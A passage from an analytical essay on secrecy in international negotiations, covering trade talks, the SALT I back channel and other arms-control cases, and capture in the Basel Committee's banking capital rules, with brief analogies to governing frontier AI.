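For example, the American proposal for ACTA in April 2010 resembled the US system under which websites take down material when a copyright owner complains. It left out the penalties for false complaints and the incentive for websites to let accused users object. But Kaminski's earlier paper found that the EU's rival proposal also omitted safeguards in the EU's own law, which is hard to attribute to American advisory committees. Officials who want stronger enforcement may drop safeguards whoever advises them. Neither proposal was included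 in the final treaty.

In *Why the secrecy behind trade talks?* (Samuelson, 2015), former trade negotiator Gary Hufbauer gave the usual defence of secrecy, that compromise is much harder when the press reports each concession. He thought that publishing negotiations in real time would essentially kill agreements of this kind.

Hufbauer's argument is a good reason not to make offers public, but it doesn't justify letting a drug company's representative read a proposal that a patients' group can't. Senator Sherrod Brown told Samuelson that he could read the TPP text only with a trade official sitting beside him, and that he couldn't take his notes out of the room. His aide couldn't read it at all, although she had clearance for CIA documents. A government could let legislators, their aides and patients' groups read the text on the same confidential terms as the companies, and the other side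 would learn nothing more about its concessions.

### Opening the beginning and the end

An undated Cato Institute paper from the time of the TPP talks divides a negotiation into three stages: a government works out its position, bargains with other governments, and asks for approval at home. The paper proposes making the first and last stages much more open and keeping the middle one partly secret. Under this proposal, anyone should be able to contribute to the government's position, but the government shouldn't have to reveal where it is weak or divided. When it asks for approval, it should explain the compromises honestly instead of presenting every clause as a way to increase exports.

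The paper argues that the internet has made secrecy more important. A draft that an official once passed to a few contacts would now reach activists everywhere at once, and negotiators would have to bargain with the public as well as each other. The paper also accepts much of the critics' case, including that modern trade agreements cover patents, labour and the environment, and that many American positions on these subjects seem to appeal mainly to special interests.

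People who want governments to publish drafts can point to ACTA. A debate at the end is of limited use when legislators can only accept or reject the agreement, as Congress must when it considers a trade agreement under its "fast track" procedure. Openness at the beginning doesn't help with clauses that appear later. *Rights Holders’ Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Pact Could Have Broad Reach* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010) reports a participant's statement that ACTA's internet chapter was the main part to change significantly in the last round of talks. The Cato plan would also let the industry committees keep their access during the middle stage unless Congress changed their membership.

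Kucik and Pelc suggest a check between bargaining and approval. WTO consultations would stay private, but the director-general would review each settlement for harm to other members. In American antitrust cases, a judge must similarly confirm that a settlement between the Justice Department and a company is in the public interest. Such a reviewer would need to see the full terms and be independent enough to reject a deal that two powerful governments wanted.

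Two recent negotiations test parts of the Cato plan. The EU published its opening proposals to India during the talks, which goes beyond the plan, and the two sides announced a deal in January 2026. Publishing a first offer therefore doesn't necessarily prevent an agreement, though the EU and India kept the later bargaining private, as the plan recommends.

The WTO's talks on its own reform went wrong at the stage that the plan would open up. In December 2025, South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, objected to reform papers that the official leading the talks had drawn up through informal consultations (South Centre, 2025). The papers had grown out of one-page notes that were written for small groups and that the full membership had never discussed. South Centre doubted that members could reach consensus on ideas they hadn't examined together. Here the small groups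 were choosing what would be negotiated, so governments outside them lost their say before bargaining began.

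## Did back channels produce better arms control treaties?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. An official American delegation under Gerard Smith met the Soviets in Helsinki and Vienna. In 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was also negotiating alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in Washington. The White House hid this negotiation from its own delegation, whereas trade negotiators usually hide their offers from the public and rival governments. Because the same leaders used both channels for the same subject, SALT is an unusually good case for comparing them.

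The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. A treaty of unlimited duration restricted anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. An Interim Agreement froze some kinds of offensive missile for five years.

### What Kissinger and Dobrynin settled alone

By late 1970 the talks were stuck. The Soviets were building offensive missiles quickly and wanted to limit only defences, while Nixon wanted to limit both. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement in return for a freeze on new land-based missiles. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses the White House tapes to follow what happened next. Nixon and Kissinger did not tell Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers or Defense Secretary Melvin Laird about this channel.

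Kissinger's stated reasons for using the back channel, which Wanis-St. John lists, were pressure from Congress, leaks by diplomats and "bureaucratic indiscipline". The tapes reveal another reason, which was Nixon's fear that Rogers and Smith would get the credit for an agreement. Nixon often talked about how much President Kennedy had gained politically from the 1963 test ban.

By May the two men had agreed in outline that their governments would conclude an ABM treaty together with an interim freeze on offensive weapons. They left the delegations to work out which weapons the freeze would cover, when it would start and how many ABM sites each side could keep.

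They reached this outline partly by removing details. Kissinger's draft of February 1971 would have stopped all new construction of land-based launchers on 1 April and barred the completion of any launcher after 1 January 1972. Dobrynin said Moscow would find a shorter text easier to handle. By 16 March the draft had no dates and no number of ABM sites, and it froze "strategic offensive weapons" without defining them. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger assured Nixon that the draft met their essential requirement but admitted that the phrase still needed an agreed definition.

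Kissinger also wanted the Soviet letter to state that the two sides would finish both agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin replied that this was implicit, and that asking the Politburo again would cause delay and ill will. Kissinger accepted his word and recorded the American understanding in memoranda. Nixon announced the breakthrough on 20 May. Within days, the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss the freeze only after the ABM agreement was fully negotiated.

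Smith's ignorance had already caused trouble. In early May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, took him on a boat trip and spent five hours describing something very close to Kissinger's own offer. Smith, who had never heard of that offer, reported a new Soviet proposal, and Kissinger had to instruct him on how to answer it. In a telephone call reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he could not tell his colleagues this wasn't the real Soviet position "because no one knows I have talked with you".

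Secrecy also left the two sides unequally prepared. In a February 1971 cable published in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr 2007), Dobrynin noted that Kissinger was "noticeably apprehensive" about discussing details without experts to help him. Dobrynin could consult specialists in the Soviet Foreign Ministry who knew about the channel, and he told Kissinger in May that his whole government had worked on each sentence. Nixon was little help because, as Kissinger recalled in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he took no interest in SALT's technical details.

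### The trouble over submarines

The most serious result was a dispute over missiles launched from submarines. When Kissinger made his offer in January 1971, he said submarines might need a special provision. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he had no proposal to make and raised the subject only so that Dobrynin wouldn't feel misled if it came up later. His February draft covered only land-based missiles, a March draft covered submarines too, and the agreed wording left open whether submarines were included.

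Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department on Smith's delegation, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* that Dobrynin had asked whether the freeze should include submarine missiles. By his account, Kissinger consulted Nixon and answered that it didn't matter much to the United States. Nitze hadn't attended the conversation and was describing it 16 years later, but Burr also found that Kissinger had at first committed himself to leaving submarines out.

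The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that any limit on land-based missiles come with one on submarines. Kissinger therefore had to ask for a submarine limit, a demand the Soviets believed he had already dropped. In April 1972 Dobrynin told him that Moscow would find it very difficult to include submarines, and that the two sides could finish fairly quickly without them.

The United States made a concession on ABM sites to bring submarines back in. It had been asking for two sites to the Soviets' one, but that same week, according to an *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, Smith was offering two each if the Soviets would change their position on submarines. The final treaty allowed two each.

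The back channel may not be entirely to blame for this. The Soviets were building a large submarine fleet, and another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that Dobrynin complained in February 1972 that a freeze would stop the Soviet programme while the Americans prepared a new one. The Soviets would probably have resisted a limit in any channel. But if Kissinger had consulted the Joint Chiefs in January 1971, he would have known to ask for a limit at the start.

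The Soviets eventually accepted a ceiling of 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles. The Americans had 41 submarines with 656 missiles, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes on the agreement. The Soviets had to retire an older missile for each new one they put to sea above a baseline, which they wanted set at 48 modern submarines. Five days before the signing, Kissinger told Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972) that the Soviets really had about 41 to 43. At 16 missiles a submarine, the difference would have let them deploy another 80 to 112 missiles without retiring any. The two sides settled on a baseline of 740 missiles, between the 688 that 43 submarines would carry and the 768 that 48 would carry.

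Nixon and Kissinger negotiated these last terms in Moscow while the delegation waited in Helsinki. Smith sent advice on how to count replacement submarines, saying it was the best he could do in the short time he had. When the delegation saw the terms, it recommended against signing the Interim Agreement. Kissinger then improved them in a late session with Leonid Smirnov, who, according to Nitze, ran all Soviet nuclear weapons production and knew every detail of it. Nitze thought that Kissinger had misunderstood part of what he was agreeing to, and that the United States had to give something up to correct it later. He said he was "furious" more about the terms themselves than about the experts being excluded. He still testified for the package because he thought the value of the ABM Treaty outweighed the flaws in a five-year freeze.

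### Would the delegation have got the same deal?

Leaders who badly want an agreement may get one whichever channel they use. Nixon wanted a summit before the 1972 election. The Soviets wanted a settlement over Berlin and were worried about Nixon's approach to China. Raymond Garthoff, another member of the delegation, told the National Security Archive that he didn't doubt the delegations could have reached a similar outcome if their governments had let them explore the same ideas.

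The boat trip supports Garthoff's view. Moscow was by then close to a decision, and Semenov could explain much the same bargain to Smith in an afternoon. But some of what the delegations discussed was for show, and a private channel let each side find out which of the other's positions were real. According to another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin told Kissinger that the Soviets were discussing a complete ABM ban with Smith only to avoid "the onus of rejecting" one.

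The back channel also let Kissinger use one negotiation to put pressure on another. When the Soviets seemed to be backing away from the link between the two agreements, he told the American ambassador to slow down the Berlin talks. Smith had no authority over those talks. The White House needed control of both negotiations to do this, but it didn't need to hide the back channel from Smith.

Political will probably explains why the two governments reached a deal at all, but it can't explain the confusion over submarines, since Nixon would have wanted a deal just as much if his experts had known about the talks. The damage came from hiding the talks from people who would have noticed the mistake. Kissinger could have shown his offers to Smith and the Joint Chiefs and still kept them out of the newspapers.

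Such a small circle might have kept the talks from leaking. Nixon and Kissinger believed that officials leaked to undermine them, and the press did learn the outline of the disagreements over SALT. Smith took the news well in May 1971, by Kissinger's account, but he later said in GBH's *Interview with Gerard Smith, 1986* (1986) that the back channel had created significant problems. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents describes many of the messages between the two men as "a dialogue of miscommunication".

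The delegation's knowledge also helped the ABM Treaty last. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted it to allow work on space-based defences. According to the National Security Archive, former SALT I negotiators criticised this reading sharply enough to damage its credibility, and the Clinton administration restored the traditional one. If two men had negotiated the treaty alone, far fewer people could have explained what its words meant. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

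### What presidents pay for ratification

A president who negotiates in private still has to win approval at home. Kissinger told Smith that the Soviets had to give up some older submarines "for Congressional reasons". The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but other presidents have found it much harder to win approval. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why doves, who would rather spend less on arms, have to concede more than hawks to win ratification.

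In their model, a politician values the resources the country doesn't spend on arms, plus its share of a disputed international prize. That share equals the country's share of the two rivals' total military effort. Hawks give the prize more weight than doves do. Suppose each country spends 20% of its resources on arms and a treaty would cut both to 10%. The table shows the value of each outcome to a dove, who gives the prize a weight of 0.5, and to a hawk, who gives it 1.

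| | No treaty | Both comply | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Hawkish president or senator | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.23 |

A senator who knows less than the president can trust a hawkish president's decision to sign, because a hawk would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. A dove would sign even if he expected cheating, because he wants to cut spending anyway, so the senator can't tell from a dove's signature whether the treaty is safe.

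A colleague who specialises in defence and has seen the intelligence can reassure her, but he may want something in return. Suppose he shares her views but belongs to the other party and would gain 0.12 from the president's defeat. A safe treaty is worth 0.10 to him, so he needs a favour worth at least 0.02 to endorse it. To endorse an unsafe one, he needs about 0.19. His endorsement for a small favour is therefore good evidence that the treaty is safe, even when everyone knows that the president gave him something for it. But this only works if other senators can see how large the favour was, which they can't if the president grants it in secret.

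Nixon conceded little to win support for SALT I. The Joint Chiefs wanted the administration to develop a new submarine and a new bomber, which Kissinger later said it had been "determined to do anyway". President Carter faced greater demands over SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, asked him to raise defence spending by 4 to 5% a year in real terms instead of 3%. Carter resisted, but in December he announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty. President Obama won approval for the New START treaty of 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

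These payments can make an agreement shallower than it looks, because a country cuts the weapons the treaty covers and builds more of other kinds. A president seeking votes for a limit on frontier models might similarly have to promise more money for military AI. Presidents could try to avoid making such promises by using an executive agreement, which doesn't need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Kreps and colleagues expect political polarisation to make this more tempting, especially for Democrats.

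The comparison covers only four agreements in detail, and events abroad differed between them. Carter had to persuade senators during a hostage crisis in Iran and alarm over Soviet troops in Cuba, so he might have offered them more than Nixon did even if he had been a hawk.

### Hidden promises and public conferences

One flaw in SALT I came from its back channel, but we can't tell from a single case whether back channels usually cause flaws. The table compares SALT I with five other negotiations on the measures of content used throughout.

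| | Reaching a deal | Depth | Precision and checkability | Who gained or lost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Froze launchers but not warheads | Satellites could count launchers; submarine terms were confused | More Soviet launchers, more American warheads | ABM Treaty lasted 30 years |
| Jupiter missiles, 1962 | Yes, in days | Both sides removed missiles | Oral, but easy to see | Turkey and Cuba had no say | Complete within six months |
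| Iran, 2013–2015 | Yes | Deep limits on enrichment | Very precise, with inspectors | Israel and Gulf states objected | United States left in 2018 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Would have been very deep | International ownership and inspection | Favoured the United States | Never tested |
| Ottawa landmine treaty, 1997 | Yes, without the largest powers | Complete ban | Clear, but no standing inspectorate | Helped civilians in mined areas | In force, with recent withdrawals |
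| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Complete ban | Routine and short-notice inspections | Firms kept trade secrets | Still in force |

Under the public terms that ended the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. He insisted that this could not be part of any public deal. Only a few of the president's advisers knew, and the administration denied making a trade.

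An unwritten promise worked here because it was simple. The Soviets could see whether the Jupiter missiles were gone, nobody needed to ratify anything, and the United States had removed the missiles by April 1963. A promise to limit the training of AI models would have none of these advantages. It would last for years, and a rival could not easily check whether anyone was keeping it. The Turkish government also had no say in a bargain about missiles on its soil. Historians have argued that hiding the concession led Americans to believe, wrongly, that Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise.

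The United States used a back channel for a more complicated subject when it met secretly with Iranian officials in Oman in 2012 and 2013. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led the main talks and brought nuclear specialists, which Kissinger had not done. The two sides prepared much of the interim deal that Iran and six world powers announced in November 2013. When the other powers saw a draft that month, France publicly objected that it was too lenient on a reactor at Arak. The final version was stricter, so showing the draft to more governments improved it. The long and exact full agreement of 2015 took almost two more years of talks, which were publicly acknowledged but held in private.

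The weakness of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was that it was easy to abandon. President Obama made it as a political commitment and never asked the Senate to ratify it, and majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. President Trump left in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The secrecy of the early talks probably had little to do with this, because opponents could read the published agreement before they fought it, and many disliked what it allowed. But Obama had avoided the concessions needed to win Senate ratification, so his successor could leave without asking Congress.

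The Baruch Plan had the opposite problem, because each side committed itself in public to the point that the other could least accept. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to a new UN commission that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that countries should destroy their bombs first and that the veto must stay. In December the commission voted 10 to 0 for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

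A private meeting might have produced a compromise on the veto, but a treaty seems very unlikely. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own at Bikini Atoll that July. If neither government wanted to give up its weapons on terms the other could accept, negotiating in private wouldn't have helped.

Campaigners against landmines had more success in public. In 1996, talks that included the main military powers and worked by consensus had produced only weak restrictions. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one quickly. Austria circulated drafts. Campaigners could attend and speak at the Oslo conference, where a two-thirds majority could outvote the rest. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the other governments refused, and it didn't sign. Russia, China and India didn't sign either.

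Openness probably helped keep exceptions out of the landmine treaty, since a delegation that proposed one had to defend it in front of campaigners. But the governments that most wanted exceptions had little power to block the treaty, so the voting rule and who was invited may have mattered more. Campaigners later checked compliance themselves and published the results, which partly made up for the lack of inspectors. The ban has been less durable among countries that fear invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. A similar treaty on frontier AI would be far less useful without the United States and China, because most of the models it needed to cover would be developed there.

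### When inspection reveals too much

Negotiating in secret can't solve every problem that military secrecy causes in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is inspection. A country will accept a limit only if it can find out whether its rival is cheating. But an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where the inspected country keeps its weapons and how to destroy them.

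Suppose one government will sign a treaty only if inspectors would catch a violation at least 70% of the time, but the other calculates that any inspection good enough to catch more than 50% of violations would expose its bases to attack. No level of inspection is acceptable to both, and negotiating in secret doesn't change that. Secrecy hides their offers from people at home, but the danger comes from what the other side would learn through inspections after the talks are over.

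Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. It also helps explain why SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. Satellites could count silos and submarines without entering anybody's territory, but they couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* projected that the main US land-based force would grow from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 during the freeze on launchers.

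Garthoff thought SALT I's one important failure was not banning multiple warheads, and that failure happened in the front channel. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban but demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which they didn't yet know how to carry out. The Soviets promptly refused. Garthoff would have offered a ban on testing instead. The Soviets hadn't yet tested a multiple-warhead system, so the absence of tests would have been good evidence that they weren't deploying one. A check like this can sometimes reveal a violation without revealing much else. But nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed, since a test ban would have given the Soviets less assurance about the Americans, who had finished their tests.

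The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention bargained in closed meetings in Geneva but regularly published a running draft. Chemical companies worried that foreign inspectors would steal their processes, so in the late 1980s governments ran trial inspections at working plants, with the industry's help, to learn what an inspector needed to see and what a company could safely hide. The resulting treaty included "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, shut down computers or limit sampling, but must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

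The companies had a chance to weaken the rules, and they won protection for their secrets. But they also accepted inspectors in their plants, and American manufacturers lobbied the Senate for the treaty. Trial inspections gave both sides evidence about what an inspection would reveal, which they could not have got by bargaining, whether in secret or in public. Governments could run similar trials at a data centre before agreeing on how to inspect one.

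The convention also allows a government to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. In 1997, during a public debate, the Senate weakened the strong inspection rules that diplomats had written in Geneva. One condition of its consent barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis.

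## Did closed talks let banks shape the Basel rules?

Chemical companies influenced the Chemical Weapons Convention, but legislatures still had to ratify it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standards for large international banks need no ratification. The Committee is a group of central bankers and supervisors who have met in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. Its standards do not have the force of treaties, so each country has to put them into its own law. Murphy and Skinner (2025) point out in *Sovereignty and Legitimacy in International Banking Law* that the national versions typically differ from the Committee's text in only minor ways.

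Countries with no seat on the Committee also use its standards. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) describes how governments with small banks and young financial markets adopt rules meant for banks with trillions of dollars in assets.

During the talks on its second accord, the Committee met in private four times a year. It published no record of who attended, what they discussed or which outside interests they consulted, according to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012). But it published drafts and invited comments, so outsiders could read its proposals without seeing how members had arrived at them.

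### How a capital ratio works

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders, not money it has borrowed from depositors and others. When loans go bad, shareholders take the loss first, so depositors are safe until the capital runs out. Banks tend to want less capital than regulators do. Lall notes that borrowed money is cheaper, largely because of tax advantages and implicit government guarantees.

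A capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The table shows an invented bank with $100 million of assets, first under the fixed risk weights of the original Basel accord and then under lower weights that the bank's own model might produce.

| Asset | Amount | Fixed weight | Counts as | Model's weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
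| Government bonds | $20m | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $40m | 50% | $20m | 15% | $6m |
| Company loans | $40m | 100% | $40m | 50% | $20m |
| Total | $100m | | $60m | | $26m |
| Capital needed at 8% | | | $4.8m | | $2.08m |

The bank owns the same assets in both cases, but it can hold $2.7 million less capital with the model. A $3 million loss on bad loans would be covered by the $4.8 million of capital it holds without the model, but would exceed the $2.08 million it holds with it.

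A model can also make a bank look safer when nothing has changed. If this bank kept its $4.8 million, its reported ratio would rise from 8% to about 18%. According to research Lall cites, large banks before the 2008 crisis could claim core capital ratios of 10% while their equity was 2% of their total assets.

### Basel I: two central banks go first

After several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese rivals would undercut them. A common standard would have solved this problem, but by 1986 the Basel Committee was deadlocked over what should count as capital.

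Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, broke the deadlock outside the Committee. Their officials worked out a joint standard in private and published it in January 1987, which surprised other members. Foreign banks needed to do business in New York and London, and the United States and Britain could make them meet the standard there. Japan agreed to terms later that year. The Committee published a draft in December and adopted the accord, now called Basel I, in July 1988. It required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets, at least half of it Tier 1, the higher-quality kind.

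Basel I was a substantive agreement, since capital levels rose sharply after it took effect. It would be odd to call rules that made banks hold more capital a case of capture, although they did bind Japanese banks to the same standards as their American competitors, as the American banks wanted. Japanese banks with large shareholdings also benefited, because banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as lower-quality capital. This helped them until the Tokyo stock market collapsed in 1990.

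Secrecy let two countries finish a text before the other members could organise against it. But the two countries' control of the main banking centres may have mattered more, because the Committee could have ignored a similar surprise from two small countries.

The accord's weak point was its crude categories. A loan to a very safe company carried the same 100% weight as a customer's overdraft, so banks had a reason to move into the riskier, more profitable assets within each category. They also moved loans off their balance sheets through securitisation, packaging loans together and selling investors a share in them. By the late 1990s, capital levels were falling again.

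### Basel II: banks win the use of their own models

In 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace Basel I. It wanted to keep the overall level of capital at least as high as before, keep competition between banks equal and cover more kinds of risk. It published drafts in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and received more than 250 comments on the second draft. This process was fairly open by the standards of international negotiation.

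Lall argues that the most important decision came before most of those comments. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large banks, had been asking regulators since 1997 to let banks use their own credit-risk models. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles", and the 1999 draft included only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000, every member of the Committee had come to support it, and a working group was settling the details informally with the IIF.

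Small banks learned of the modelling approach when they read the 2001 draft. An official of an American community banks' association told Lall that the approach was by then "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China objected that it favoured the largest banks in rich countries. The Committee made only minor changes to the approach before adopting Basel II in 2004.

The gains went mostly to large banks. In a 2006 study, the Committee estimated that required capital would fall by up to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard approach. An American study estimated an average fall of 15.5% for the advanced group. Its members' own figures therefore showed that the Committee had missed its first two aims.

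Under the first draft, any bank holding $100 million of the safest securitised loans would have needed $1.6 million of capital, because the risk weight was 20%. After large banks complained, the Committee cut the weight to as little as 7% for banks using models, which reduced the capital required to as little as $560,000. The weight stayed at 20% for the smaller banks on the standard approach.

By the time the Committee opened its talks, regulators had planned around the models and large banks had spent heavily on new systems. Changing course was therefore expensive, which put opponents of the models at a disadvantage. Drug companies similarly gained an advantage over patients' groups by seeing American trade proposals early.

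Basel II can't have done much to cause the 2008 crisis, because European banks had only just begun to use it and American banks hadn't started. But the Committee had already allowed banks to use their own models for trading losses in the mid-1990s. In 1993 it had proposed a standard charge for these losses. In March 1995 its chairman and the head of the IIF met at a social occasion and agreed to hold informal, strictly confidential discussions. The Committee accepted the banks' models the next month, even though its own tests showed that different models produced very different charges for the same portfolio.

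### Basel III: tougher rules, slowly

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, demanded stricter rules on bank capital. In December 2009 the Committee published far-reaching proposals. Lall thinks the G20 could resist the banks because its leaders worked in public and had to win approval at home. But voters were also furious with banks at the time, so it's hard to tell how much the publicity mattered.

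The details then went back to the Committee, and the IIF campaigned against them. The IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. A study by the Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another body of regulators, estimated a loss of only 0.38% over five years. A month after publishing that figure, regulators still settled on a fairly modest increase.

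The minimum for the highest-quality capital rose from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, with another 2.5% as a buffer. For the invented bank on fixed weights, the requirement rises from $1.2 million to $4.2 million, including the buffer. Banks had until 2019 to comply in full. The Committee also introduced a 3% leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, so a bank could own assets worth up to 33 times its Tier 1 capital. As the IIF had asked, the Committee widened the list of assets that banks could count as easy to sell in an emergency.

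Parts of Basel III turned out tougher than Lall expected when he called it a failure in 2011. The leverage ratio, which he feared would stay voluntary, became a binding standard in 2018. The extra capital requirement for the largest banks also became binding.

In December 2017 the Committee also partly reversed its 2004 concession to banks. Under the new rule, a bank that uses its own models can't count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach. If the standard weights were those in the table, the invented bank's assets would count as at least $43.5 million, and it would need $3.48 million of capital instead of $2.08 million. But this floor doesn't apply in full until 2028, so large banks will have had some benefit for about 20 years from a concession that regulators came to regret.

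### Was it capture or expertise?

The argument about Basel is over whether large banks captured the Committee or the Committee honestly relied on their expertise. Close contact between them doesn't prove capture, because supervisors who wanted only a safe banking system would also have talked to the banks, which had the best data and employed the people who built the models. The main studies of this question use different kinds of evidence.

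Lall makes the strongest case for regulatory capture. He used Committee documents, press reports and interviews to compare the Committee's first proposals, the industry's requests and the final text. In the cases he lists, the text nearly always moved toward what the industry wanted. He attributes this to timing, because large banks learned the Committee's plans early through personal contacts. In his account, legislatures could have reversed the result later but had little hope of following the technical detail. However, he chose provisions on which the Committee had fallen short of its aims, so his list may leave out many of the industry's defeats.

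Eleni Tsingou, writing about Basel II in 2008, put less weight on lobbying. She described supervisors and senior bankers as one policy community, with shared training, career paths and ideas about good regulation. Officials in this community didn't need persuading that banks' models were the modern way to measure risk. Her evidence covers who belonged to these circles and how their ideas became official policy. It explains why nobody in the talks might have noticed a problem, but it can't show that a more varied group would have chosen differently.

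Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews with people involved in Basel II and found that banks' influence was weaker and more uneven than the capture thesis implies, despite their access to the Basel Committee. Some well-known decisions fit his view. The industry wanted banks to be allowed to use their own models of how losses on different loans move together, but the Committee refused. It also introduced a capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures, over the industry's objections, though it reduced the amount.

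Michael Barr and Geoffrey Miller defended the Committee's procedures in *Global Administrative Law* (2006). They pointed to the published drafts and comments, the impact studies, and the further round of public rule-making in countries such as the United States. That further round had some effect, as US regulators delayed Basel II and limited the reductions in capital after the American study showed how large they would be. Small banks and poorer countries could also comment, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on their comments.

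These findings are largely compatible, because banks could have lost many arguments, as Young found, and still won the one worth most to them.

Mistakes that all favour banks suggest capture rather than honest reliance on their expertise, just as one-sided mistakes suggest that a negotiator is disloyal rather than unskilled. The mistakes that Lall describes all left banks with too little capital. But a lower requirement isn't always a mistake. Basel I probably required too much capital against loans to very safe companies, and an honest regulator would have listened when banks complained.

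The requests that the evidence contradicted are therefore the most revealing. Suppose banks make 20 requests, and the evidence supports ten and contradicts ten. An honest committee and a captured one might both grant nine of the supported requests, so we couldn't tell the committees apart by those requests alone. But the honest committee might grant only one of the contradicted requests, while the captured one might grant eight.

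The Committee seems to have granted a bad request when it allowed banks' trading models. Its own tests had given it reason to doubt them in 1995. In 1998, banks lost money on Russian bonds in ways their models hadn't predicted, and the International Monetary Fund criticised the models for neglecting extreme events. An honest regulator can misjudge a model, but it should re-examine the model after it fails. By Lall's account, nobody on the Committee questioned the models when it drafted Basel II in 1999.

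Even an admission of influence can be hard to interpret. A former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced the Committee that credit derivatives needed less capital because they were easy to sell and had caused few losses, which sounds like misplaced trust in experts. But the member also said that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks", which sounds more like pressure.

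National interests may also explain weak rules. Germany, for example, resisted higher ratios in 2010 because many of its banks would have struggled to meet them. A government protecting its banks may push for the same rules as a regulator that banks have captured.

The Committee's secrecy makes capture by banks hard to prove or disprove. Public minutes recording who proposed each change, and why, would settle much of the question. If the Committee published its records after some years, researchers could check whether members with industry ties argued differently from the rest. A body that set AI standards with help from developers could also publish its records after a delay.

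### Did an open process resist the banks any better?

Since 2023, the United States has been trying to put the last part of Basel III into law, a stage bankers call the "endgame". US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer the significant ones. This process is much more open than the Committee's, and it shows how successfully an industry can influence rules in public.

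On 27 July 2023 the agencies proposed changes that would have raised requirements for common equity, the highest-quality capital, by 16% across the banks affected, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023). PwC's *Basel III endgame* (2024) puts the increase at about 19% for the largest and most complex banks. Michael Barr, who had defended the Basel Committee's consultations in 2006, was in charge of the proposal at the Federal Reserve. Its governors approved the proposal by four votes to two, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023).

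The banking industry publicly opposed the Basel III endgame proposal. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, ran an advertising campaign against it (Cadwalader, *Industry Trades Really Don't Like The Basel III Endgame Proposal*, 2023). It also paid for a critical study by Saunders (2024), which discloses the funding. Trade groups hinted that they would sue, arguing that the agencies hadn't justified the rule with evidence (American Banker, *Industry says Basel rule violates law if it isn't revised*).

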